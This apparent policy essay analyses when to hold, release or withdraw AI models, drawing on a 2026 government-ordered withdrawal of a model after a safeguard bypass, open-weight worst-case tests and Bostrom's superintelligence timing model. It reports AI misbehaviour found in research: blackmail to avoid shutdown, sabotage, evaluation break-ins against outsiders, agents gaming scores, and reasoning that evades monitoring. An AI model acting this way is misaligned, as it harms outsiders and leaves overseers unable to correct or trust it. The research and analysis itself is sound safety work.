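The government let Mythos return first, approving access for a limited group on June 26. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access the next day, 19 days after the order.

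In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Like a second angioplasty, the repair had a drawback, because the classifier also blocks more of users' harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

#### What the withdrawal showed

Access to a hosted model can end within hours, but the June shutdown was an easy case because Fable was only three days old and Opus 4.8 was ready to replace it. GPT-4o, by contrast, had been the default for more than a year. Hospitals or banks that had used a model for that long might not manage without it for even an evening.

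Anthropic also could not remove only the foreign nationals covered by the order. It could remove either everyone or no one. A developer that may need to exclude users by country, industry or type has to build a way to identify them before the release.

A developer that can withdraw a model may not be willing to. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. The company may well have been right about the evidence, but it also had customers to keep and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The government could force a withdrawal, although the Harvard Law Review essay calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain", since it is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A release plan therefore can't assume that an outside authority will step in, or that it will be right if it does.

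After the shutdown, users still had whatever they had taken from Fable. Anthropic had partly prepared for this by requiring 30-day retention of customers' Fable data, so it could review how people had used the model. Such records help a developer warn victims and close accounts, but they don't erase the results.

After the episode, Anthropic proposed scoring each new way around its safeguards, partly by how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Both affect how much time a developer has to respond. The company also planned to have a team watch the main channels around the clock for reports of new ways around the safeguards. This should shorten the time it takes to notice a problem, which is the slowest part of many withdrawals.

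### Open weights: a release with no withdrawal

Once a developer has published a model's weights, taking down the download page does not remove the copies people already have, and a safer version helps only if they install it. Governments also have little power over those copies. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, US export rules exempt software already widely distributed.

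In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. He said the company needed more time for safety tests because it could not pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released two versions of the model, called gpt-oss, on August 5.

For their main test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers tried to build the most dangerous version a skilled attacker could make from the model they planned to publish. They also tested the planned model itself. To build the dangerous version, they trained away the model's refusals, then trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag contests, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

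The altered model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" danger level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This is the right kind of test for a release whose safeguards anyone can remove. But it measured what attackers could do in two areas in the summer of 2025, and copies of the model will still exist when attackers have better training methods and tools. Also, because the test compares a model with those already public, each release raises the baseline for the next. A series of developers could each add a small risk and together add a large one.

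#### The case for openness

A release that can't be undone can be an advantage for users. Nobody can take a downloaded model away from them on a few hours' notice, as happened with Fable, or replace it with one they like less, as happened with GPT-4o. They can also run it on their own machines without sending private data to its developer.

Openness also helps outsiders find faults. They can find some in hosted models, as the Amazon researchers did with the Fable bypass, but with the weights they can also examine a model's internal activity, alter it to see what changes, and repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later. Researchers can't rerun experiments on the later GPT-4o to check claims about it, because OpenAI has not kept a fixed version available. But finding a fault in an open model doesn't fix it in copies whose owners never update them, and attackers may learn from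 the discovery where to look.

The lasting benefits are mostly a reason to publish eventually. If a developer waits three months and then publishes, researchers and users still get a permanent copy and lose only three months of its use. If it publishes now and finds a serious danger next month, it cannot undo the release. The argument for publishing at once is stronger when others have already released something similar, because waiting then prevents less harm.

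The invented figures from the speed calculation show how much this can matter. Suppose a three-month hold would lose 30 units of benefit but prevent the harm entirely. If the model is hosted, a failure causes 110 units of harm plus, say, 40 units of disruption to users when the developer withdraws it, for a total of 150. Releasing now is better than holding as long as the chance of failure is below 20% (30/150).

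If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw the model, so there is no disruption from withdrawal. But the harm continues at 2 units a day until defences catch up. If that takes 300 days and 60 units of harm still follow, the failure does 660 units of harm in total. Releasing now is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 4.5%. A developer that thinks the chance is 10% should release the hosted version of the model now and hold the open-weight version.

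### How fast each measure works and what it leaves behind

The times below come from the cases above where available. They start when the developer decides to act, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem.

| Measure | Speed | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Send sensitive requests to another model | Immediate once the system is in place | Earlier answers; users who did not get the model they chose |
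| Suspend an abusive user | Potentially minutes | Anything the user saved; the user may open another account |
| Train and add a new filter | Under three weeks for Fable 5 | Earlier answers; more blocking of harmless requests |
| Withdraw a hosted model in an emergency | Under seven hours for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Saved code, known software flaws and imitations trained on its answers; customers without a service |
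| Retire a hosted model with notice | Two weeks for GPT-4o in ChatGPT; six months for some API models | Users' attachment and habits; any versions still available elsewhere |
| Remove published weights from a download page | Potentially minutes, but it recalls no copies | Every downloaded copy and every altered version |

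## Estimating what a longer hold would establish

A developer that can't undo a release has more reason to hold it back, but a hold helps only if the developer learns or fixes something in that time. What it learns also has to stay true after the release. Assurance covers one version of a model with certain tools and certain users, and any of these can change within months.

Experiments from 2026 show that developers can reduce a known, measurable fault within days. The improvement carried over to new situations better when the model was taught to reason about a kind of problem than when it was trained on cases like the test. There is much less evidence that the improvement survives long training on other tasks, and neither kind of training helps with a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

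### What a developer can do with weeks, months or a year

The durations below are rough estimates.

| Work | Time needed | What it could show | What would make the result expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capability tests | Weeks | Whether the model can do a dangerous task with today's tools | Better tools, more computing time per task, or a new version |
| Outside evaluation | Weeks to months | Whether assessors find dangers that the developer missed | A new version, or a change to the safeguards they tested |
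| Retraining and retesting | Days to months | Whether a known fault becomes rarer, including in unfamiliar situations | Further training, or uses unlike those in the tests |
| Interpretability (studying a model's internal activity) | Weeks with existing tools, a year or more for new ones | What lay behind a behaviour, including things the model did not write down | A new version that works differently inside |
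| Safety case | Months, since it relies on the other work | Whether the evidence as a whole supports release in a stated setting | A false assumption, or new users and settings |

More tests of the same kind bring diminishing returns. If a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day. Another 10,000 tests without a failure would lower the limit to 150. Both limits assume that the tests resemble real use.

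Capability tests also become less informative as models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks the model can complete half the time. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's test was nearly saturated. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR then added harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Timing one person on a task that long takes more than three working days. A developer that wants another month for capability tests should first check that those tests can still distinguish its new model from the last one.

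Outside evaluators can examine more than test scores if the developer lets them. METR spent several months investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw internal training metrics and the scores of unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A review like this can tell the developer and the reviewer a lot, but everyone else has to trust conclusions they can't fully check.

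Outside testing can also stall. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and could not resume most testing until around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A six-week hold that depended on those tests might have ended with no result.

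Interpretability can reveal things that a model's answers don't. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Models often suspect that they are being tested, which weakens test evidence, and the tool revealed some cases where Claude suspected this but did not say so.

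A year of such work is more likely to produce better tools for particular problems than a full account of how a model works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's team gave up on ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of practical problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

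A safety case brings all this evidence together, but several arguments may be weaker than they look if they share an assumption. Suppose a case has three arguments, each sufficient alone and each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in about 1 of 1,000 such cases. If they depend on the same doubtful assumption, all three could be wrong in as many as 100. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that this could make a safety case catastrophically misleading when AI agents do the research, even if none of them tries to deceive anyone. A post with the same title explains that this could happen because the agents share weights and training data, and the human researchers who check them share biases.

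### How quickly results expire

A held model stays the same while the world around it changes. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, other models could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long after a three-month hold and ten times as long after a one-year hold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A hold of fixed length therefore spans more change than it used to.

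Time affects some results more than others. A finding that a filter blocks every known attack may last only until someone invents a new attack or uses a stronger model to search for one. A finding that the held model gives attackers little beyond what they can already get is likely to become safer to rely on as rival models improve. A finding that the model is uniquely dangerous can also expire if a competitor releases a similar one.

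A new version of the model can invalidate more of the evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a developer showed last year that it could catch bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning, it would have to show this again for the new model.

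Repeating the same alignment training on a new version doesn't guarantee the same result. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the behaviour their developer wanted, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values depending on which documents they had seen.

### Whether alignment training lasts

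The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had found that its models sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They measured the training data in tokens, which are short pieces of text.

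| Added training data | Tokens | Average misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the model behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

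Training on the larger set of test-like cases and training on the advice conversations produced similar scores on these tests. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit of the model's wider behaviour. Training on the test-like cases didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on the advice conversations had the best overall score. In those conversations, a person faced the dilemma and the model only had to reason about it, so the model had to apply what it had learned to a different kind of situation to do well on the tests.

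Anthropic relied on the narrower method for Claude Sonnet 4.5, training it on dilemmas similar to those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues call the narrow approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. The test score then becomes a poor surrogate measure, as when a patient's blood test improves but their health does not.

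The quality of the examples also mattered. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When they skipped that step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. A developer that allows two weeks for retraining could therefore use the full two weeks and still have the wrong data.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The gains lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But that round used tasks designed to make the model harmless, so it was an easy test.

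OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from a related method. Documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in similar settings, but the effect tended to disappear after the model's reasoning training. In more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, it made little difference whether the model had read about aligned or misaligned AIs. OpenAI describes these as early results for one model. The documents and the later training differed from Anthropic's, so the two companies' results don't contradict each other. They give a developer good reason to run its final tests after the last stage of training, because a gain measured earlier may be gone by release.

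Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement from a statement of priorities, not an experimental result, but it comes from a team that investigates the failures of newer models. It is compatible with the earlier findings because Kutasov and colleagues showed that training can carry over when researchers choose the data well, not that it usually does. They also acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence about how their methods work on larger models. A developer proposing to retrain during a hold should therefore assume that the improvement will be narrow and look for evidence that it isn't.

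### How fast safety work can move

Some safety work now takes days. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, bias and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to the model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate evaluator.

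The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods closed between 26% of the gap to a perfect score (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success). The improvements carried over to a test the agents never saw and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers addressed, after an average of 6.4 hours.

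That comparison favors the agents. The human researchers had up to eight hours each and, unlike the agents, couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts per fault, so it probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the experiment as evidence that agents can search through many methods, which people can then refine, rather than as proof that agents are better researchers.

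In a later experiment that was closer to a real release, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues report that this work closed 65% of the safety gap in automated audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This suggests that a developer wouldn't need a long hold to reduce faults it can already measure. But the researchers did not check whether the gains survived long reinforcement learning on other tasks, where OpenAI's results are most concerning.

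The agents also needed people to supply good tests. When they worked towards a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. They can't yet reliably produce good tests themselves. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For an unfamiliar danger, developers may therefore spend most of a hold working out how to measure it. Harder faults may also appear only when a model works alone for days, in which case each attempted fix would take days to check instead of half an hour.

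People also have to check the agents' work. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs at Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read the records often got the wrong impression. So even if agents finish in two days, a developer may need weeks to find out whether their result is sound.

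Building a new testing method can take much longer. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic finished on October 6, nearly three months early but more than seven months after it started. A developer that began such a project when it decided to hold a model would have waited most of a year for the result.

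### Finding faults before release or in use

Some people doubt that waiting helps much, because real faults tend to appear when a model is doing real work. Their doubt is reasonable for faults that are rare but not catastrophic. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. After release, at a million uses a day, it would appear about ten times on the first day, and the developer could study actual cases.

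Incidents in summer 2026 also support this view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during evaluations because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. In a separate incident at AISI, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both faults in reports on earlier models, but knowing about them had not been enough to prevent the incidents. Within a month of reporting the first three, however, it had announced changes to its practices.

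The same incidents also support caution. The evaluators learned how serious the faults were only after the models had acted against outsiders who had not agreed to take part. This shows that learning from real conditions can hurt other people, though it doesn't show what a normal public release would have done, because the models were running without their cyber safeguards. If a fault could help someone cause a pandemic or shut down a power grid, the first clear case of it would be a disaster.

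Several protections may also fail together. *Returning to ARC* argues that even optimists about monitoring and control expect these methods to break down once humans can no longer recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), evhub, a researcher writing for colleagues at Anthropic, considered most current models fairly well aligned but was very worried about future ones. On this view, a good record with past models is weak evidence about a much more capable one.

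Both positions are reasonable, but for different faults. Release is a good way to find a fault if each case does little damage, someone will notice it quickly and the developer can fix it. A hold is better when a single case would be intolerable and the work planned for the hold has a fair chance of finding the fault. If neither testing nor use would reveal a fault because it does its damage slowly or out of sight, a longer hold for the same tests won't help. The developer would need a new way to detect it.

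### Questions for anyone who proposes a delay

Before working out how long to wait, a reviewer can ask the person proposing the delay:

1. **What will you know at the end that you don't know now?** "More about safety" is too vague. The answer should name the fault and the setting.
2. **What result would change the decision?** If the developer would release the model whatever it found, the tests can't justify the hold. If no result would allow a release, the proposal is to cancel the model, and the developer should debate it as that.
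3. **Could this work detect the fault at the rate that matters?** Ten thousand tests say little about a one-in-a-million failure.
4. **Will you measure success with something you didn't train on?** The reviewer should ask for an audit that covers different situations and takes place after the last stage of training.
5. **What would make the result out of date?** The developer should list the changes to the model, its tools or its users that would require a new test.
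6. **Can the work start now?** A hold spent waiting for an evaluator or building a test has the same cost as any other.

For the model that finds software flaws, a developer could propose a six-week hold, with four weeks for an outside team to try to make the model attack systems it has no permission to enter and two weeks for repairs. This is better than asking for six weeks "to complete further safety testing", which would leave these questions unanswered. If the team succeeded, the developer would fix the fault and have a different team try again before release. If the team failed, the developer would release the model on the planned date, and repeat the test before giving the model a new tool or replacing it with a new version.

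## Calculating how long to wait

A hold is worth extending only while the expected harm that another month prevents is greater than the benefit lost by waiting. To calculate how long to wait, a developer needs to estimate how quickly delay destroys the benefit, how likely a release today is to fail irrecoverably, and how quickly safety work is lowering that chance. For the same starting risk, the answer can be two weeks or several decades, depending on the other estimates and on what counts as a loss.

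### A simple waiting rule

Let a successful release today be worth 1 unit. Delay destroys the benefit at rate m a year, so e^(−mt) is left after t years. The chance of an irrecoverable failure, which would leave no benefit at all, starts at P₀ and falls at rate k a year:

P(t) = P₀e^(−kt).

The expected value of releasing at time t is the benefit still available multiplied by the chance of success:

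V(t) = e^(−mt)(1 − P(t)).

Waiting a little longer loses value in proportion to m(1 − P) and gains it in proportion to kP, because the release becomes less likely to fail. The best moment comes when the two are equal:

kP = m(1 − P), which gives P = m/(k + m).

The developer should therefore wait until the risk falls to m/(k + m), and release at once if it is already that low. The wait is

t = (1/k) ln[P₀(k + m)/m].

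Suppose that each year of delay destroys 2% of the benefit (m = 0.02) and that a release today has a 20% chance of failing irrecoverably. Releasing today is then worth 0.80.

| k | Fall in risk per year | Release when risk reaches | Wait | Expected value at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 50% (already below) | None | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 16.7% | 1.8 years | 0.80 |
| 0.23 | 21% | 8.0% | 4.0 years | 0.85 |
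| 0.5 | 39% | 3.8% | 3.3 years | 0.90 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.4% | 0.8 years | 0.98 |

The best wait is shorter when safety work progresses either very quickly or very slowly. When k is 5, safety work removes nearly all the risk within a year. When k is 0.02, a year's delay barely lowers the risk, so the developer gains nothing by waiting. The longest wait, about four years, occurs at a value of k between these two. The gain from waiting can be small. At k = 0.1, a hold of 1.8 years raises the expected value by less than 0.5%.

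Suppose the developer first releases the system to a small group, and this limited stage catches and reverses three quarters of the failures. The chance of an irrecoverable failure drops from 20% to 5%. With k = 0.5, the wait falls from 3.3 years to about half a year, and the expected value rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The remaining risk at release is still 3.8%, but the developer reaches it almost three years sooner.

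This assumes that k stays the same. If the limited stage and the safety work both find the easy faults, the ones left over will be harder to remove and k will be lower. Below k = 0.38, the rule is to release at once, because waiting would reduce the remaining 5% too little to justify the delay. The remaining 5% may still be unacceptable.

### A release that loses value quickly

A loss of 2% a year is reasonable for a benefit that lasts decades, but a commercial model can lose most of its value within a year as rivals release better ones. Suppose that for the model that finds software flaws, m is 1, so a one-year delay loses 63% of the benefit. If k is 5 and the starting risk is again 20%, the developer should release when the risk reaches 16.7%, which takes 13 days.

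Few people would accept a one-in-six chance of irrecoverable failure to avoid a few months' delay. The rule allows it because it counts a failure as no worse than never releasing the model. If attackers used the model to shut down hospitals, the harm to other people could be far larger than the benefit lost. Let a failure cost D units. The expected value becomes

V(t) = e^(−mt)[1 − (1 + D)P(t)],

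and the developer should release when the risk reaches m/[(1 + D)(k + m)].

With D = 9, that risk is 1.7% and the wait is six months. A limited first stage that catches three quarters of the failures would shorten the wait to under three months. This version assumes that the harm and the benefit shrink at the same rate, as they might if rivals were about to release similar models.

Counting the harm also reverses the advice for slow safety progress. With k = 0.02, the original rule was to release at once. With D = 9, releasing at once has an expected value of −1, which is worse than never releasing, and the formula gives a wait of 36 years. In practice the developer would have to cancel the release or find a faster way to make the model safe. Slow safety progress is a reason to release now only if a failure would not be much worse than going without the system.

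### What else the rule leaves out

Using a constant m means assuming that waiting reduces the benefit at a steady rate, but the benefit may disappear all at once. If a rival will release a similar model in two months, the developer may lose little by waiting seven weeks and most of the benefit by waiting nine.

Treating k as a known constant ignores diminishing returns, since developers usually fix the easiest problems first. It also ignores uncertainty about k. Suppose that m is 0.02, the starting risk is 20%, and k is equally likely to be 0.5 or zero. A developer that had to commit to a release date today should wait 2.1 years. It would do better to check its progress and change the date, but that may be difficult. After six months, the risk would be 15.6% if k were 0.5 and still 20% if k were zero, and few tests could distinguish those two risks.

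The rule also assumes that a held system is harmless, but thieves could steal its weights, or it could cause an accident during testing. If holding the system carries an annual risk w of irrecoverable failure, the developer should replace m with m + w. With w = 0.05, the 3.3-year wait falls to about one year.

### Bypass surgery and the launch of superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this kind of calculation to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares launching it to bypass surgery for advanced heart disease. Without the operation, his imagined patient would live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of death. The patient might die during surgery, but would gain many years of better health if it succeeded.

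In this comparison, bypass stands for launching the system, while in the rest of the medical template it stands for holding a system back. The alternative to surgery here is no treatment instead of angioplasty. Bostrom uses the comparison to argue that not launching is dangerous too, since about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill them.

His first calculation allows only two choices, launching now or never. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

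(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The 97% comes almost entirely from the number of years that success would add to people's lives. If success extended average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the same formula would give 33%.

Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. While people wait, they die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year, and safety research lowers the risk of launching. The result nearly matches the simple waiting rule, with m equal to the death rate. The two match exactly in the limiting case where life after launch is so good that the years before it have negligible value by comparison. The table applies his formulas to a starting risk of 20% that falls at k = 0.5.

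| Assumptions | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 4.6% | 2.9 years |
| Discount future years at 3% | 4.4% | 3.0 years |
| Same discount; life after launch is twice as good | 7.1% | 2.1 years |
| Same discount; life after launch is ten times as good | 9.4% | 1.5 years |
| Same discount; life after launch is better without limit | 9.9% | 1.4 years |

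Discounting alone lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of distant benefits but barely reduces the weight of the risk of dying soon. If life after launch would be much better, impatience to reach it favors a shorter wait. But even an unlimited improvement doesn't justify launching immediately here, because people must survive the launch to enjoy it.

Bostrom's main practical advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a version of his model in which the pace of safety work changes. Before anyone can build superintelligence, researchers have to study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test and adjust it directly, and use its abilities to help them. Bostrom assumes that safety work then progresses very fast for weeks or months, and more slowly but still fast for about a year, before reaching diminishing returns. Under many of his settings, the best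 plan is to pause for months or a few years once the system exists. Under some, it is also worth speeding up the earlier period to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner.

An example with invented numbers shows why the waiting rule gives a short pause. Suppose the risk is 20% when the system first exists, m is 0.025, and k is 5 for three months, 1 for the next year and 0.1 after that. The risk falls to 5.7% in the first three months and reaches the release point of 2.4% about ten months later, so the pause lasts about 13 months. The advice to pause briefly depends on that early burst of progress, which is an assumption about systems that nobody has yet been able to study.

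In another version, the developer doesn't know the risk and must learn it from tests. Bostrom starts with seven equally likely values for the risk, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. The system's chance of failing each test equals its true risk. If the system doesn't improve between tests, one pass lowers the average to about 20% and one failure raises it to about 80%. The best plan is then a policy for responding to results rather than a fixed release date. Such tests can distinguish a terrible system from a fairly good one, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

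Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again, or push the work towards less careful developers. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead for precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, which may be shorter than the pause his model favours.

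### Objections to the calculation

The calculation counts only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds this especially striking because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future. A delay would only postpone those lives, while extinction would prevent all of them.

Including future people can greatly change how long to wait. Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the risk of launching against the risk of extinction from other causes. When future people are included, m in the simple rule becomes the yearly chance of extinction rather than the rate at which individuals die. If that chance is 0.1% a year, with a starting risk of 20% and k = 0.5, the wait is 9.2 years and the acceptable risk is 0.2%.

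Bostrom says that he is leaving the question of future generations for later work, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It is reasonable to examine one part of a hard moral question at a time. Haggstrom replies that a researcher is responsible for choosing which part to publish first, and fears that policymakers will take the result as advice. The disclaimer is enough for a reader who wants to know what follows from one moral view, but anyone who quotes the 97% figure in a policy debate would first need to account for future generations.

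Another objection is that the calculation leaves out the patient's own wishes. Haggstrom guesses that most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence.

Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. To allow for this caution, he uses a standard curve from health economics in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. Using that curve in the first calculation without discounting lowers the threshold only from 97% to about 93%. But the curve comes from studies of choices about life and health today, and it may be a poor guide to how people value a life of 1,400 years.

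Bostrom also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not that they would risk everyone else's life to live longer. He also argues that grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake roughly balance younger people who would hurry for their parents' sake. That leaves out anyone who, like Haggstrom, cares about people not yet born.

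Even people who cared only about themselves would disagree about when to launch. With a starting risk of 20% and k = 0.5, the best wait under the simple rule is zero for someone with eight years left to live and 3.6 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people would generally gain from an earlier launch, and argues that giving priority to those who are worst off would make the best launch date earlier.

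The hardest objection is to the formula's use of an average. Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula could also stand for the share of the population that dies. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, two more than without the launch, so launching would score higher under the formula, even though most people would call it a massacre.

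A defender can answer that in the main calculation everyone faces the same danger and has the same prospects, so nobody dies for someone else's benefit. That difference matters, but the conclusion then depends on the benefits reaching everyone. The shared danger also makes the comparison with surgery less apt, since a patient who accepts a dangerous operation risks only their own life. In addition, the formula treats death as the worst outcome, although a launch that left people alive under permanent oppression could be worse.

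### When waiting teaches something

In the calculation so far, waiting has mainly made the system safer. It can also reveal whether the system was safe to begin with. Economists call the value of being able to decide later, with better information, *option value*. It is greatest when the decision is hard to reverse.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has an 80% chance of being harmless and a 20% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it now brings 100 units of benefit if it is harmless and does 300 units of harm if it is dangerous. A three-month delay would reduce the benefit to 90 units. The developer could also give a tenth of the users access during the delay, which would recover one unit of the lost benefit if the model is harmless and cause a tenth of the harm if it is dangerous.

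| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 |
| Hold for three months, if the hold reveals the danger | 0.8 × 90 = 72 |
| Limited release for three months, if it reveals the danger | 0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 30 = 67 |
| Release to everyone now, if the developer can stop the harm at 30 units | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74 |

Holding the system is better than a limited release if both would reveal the danger. If only real use would reveal it, holding achieves nothing, and a limited release is much better than releasing to everyone. If the developer can reverse most of the harm, it has little reason to hold the system or limit its release.

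A limited release helps only if limiting the number of users also limits the damage. If one user in the first group could cause the full 300 units of harm, the expected value of a limited release would fall to about 13, below that of an immediate full release and far below that of a hold that reveals the danger.

### Learning from time and learning from use

Economists disagree about how soon to adopt new technologies partly because they make different assumptions about how society learns of the harms. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society learns about harms at a pace that doesn't depend on anyone's decisions. Society then learns just as much if it waits, which favours delay, especially if the harm would be hard to undo. Joshua Gans changed that assumption so that people learn only if they adopt the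 technology. They then learn nothing by waiting, which favours earlier use, provided that they can reverse it once they discover a problem.

In their own model, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a developer learns privately as it works, while a regulator doesn't know what the developer will discover or when. They also assume that development is irreversible, because people who have learned to build something will always know how. The regulator wants the rule that performs best in the worst case. They find that the regulator can achieve this by charging a fixed fee at the start and then allowing free development up to a hard limit.

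Letting the developer proceed freely below the limit works because the developer is more eager to continue than society is, so evidence bad enough to make the developer stop would make society want to stop too. The limit protects against the developer growing more confident only because nothing has gone wrong yet.

Suppose that a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that each stage of development has a 10% chance of revealing the danger if it exists. After five stages with no sign of danger, the chance that the technology is dangerous is still 13%. A developer that would gain 100 units from a safe technology and lose 100 from a dangerous one should continue. If society would lose 1,000 units from a dangerous one, it should stop the development.

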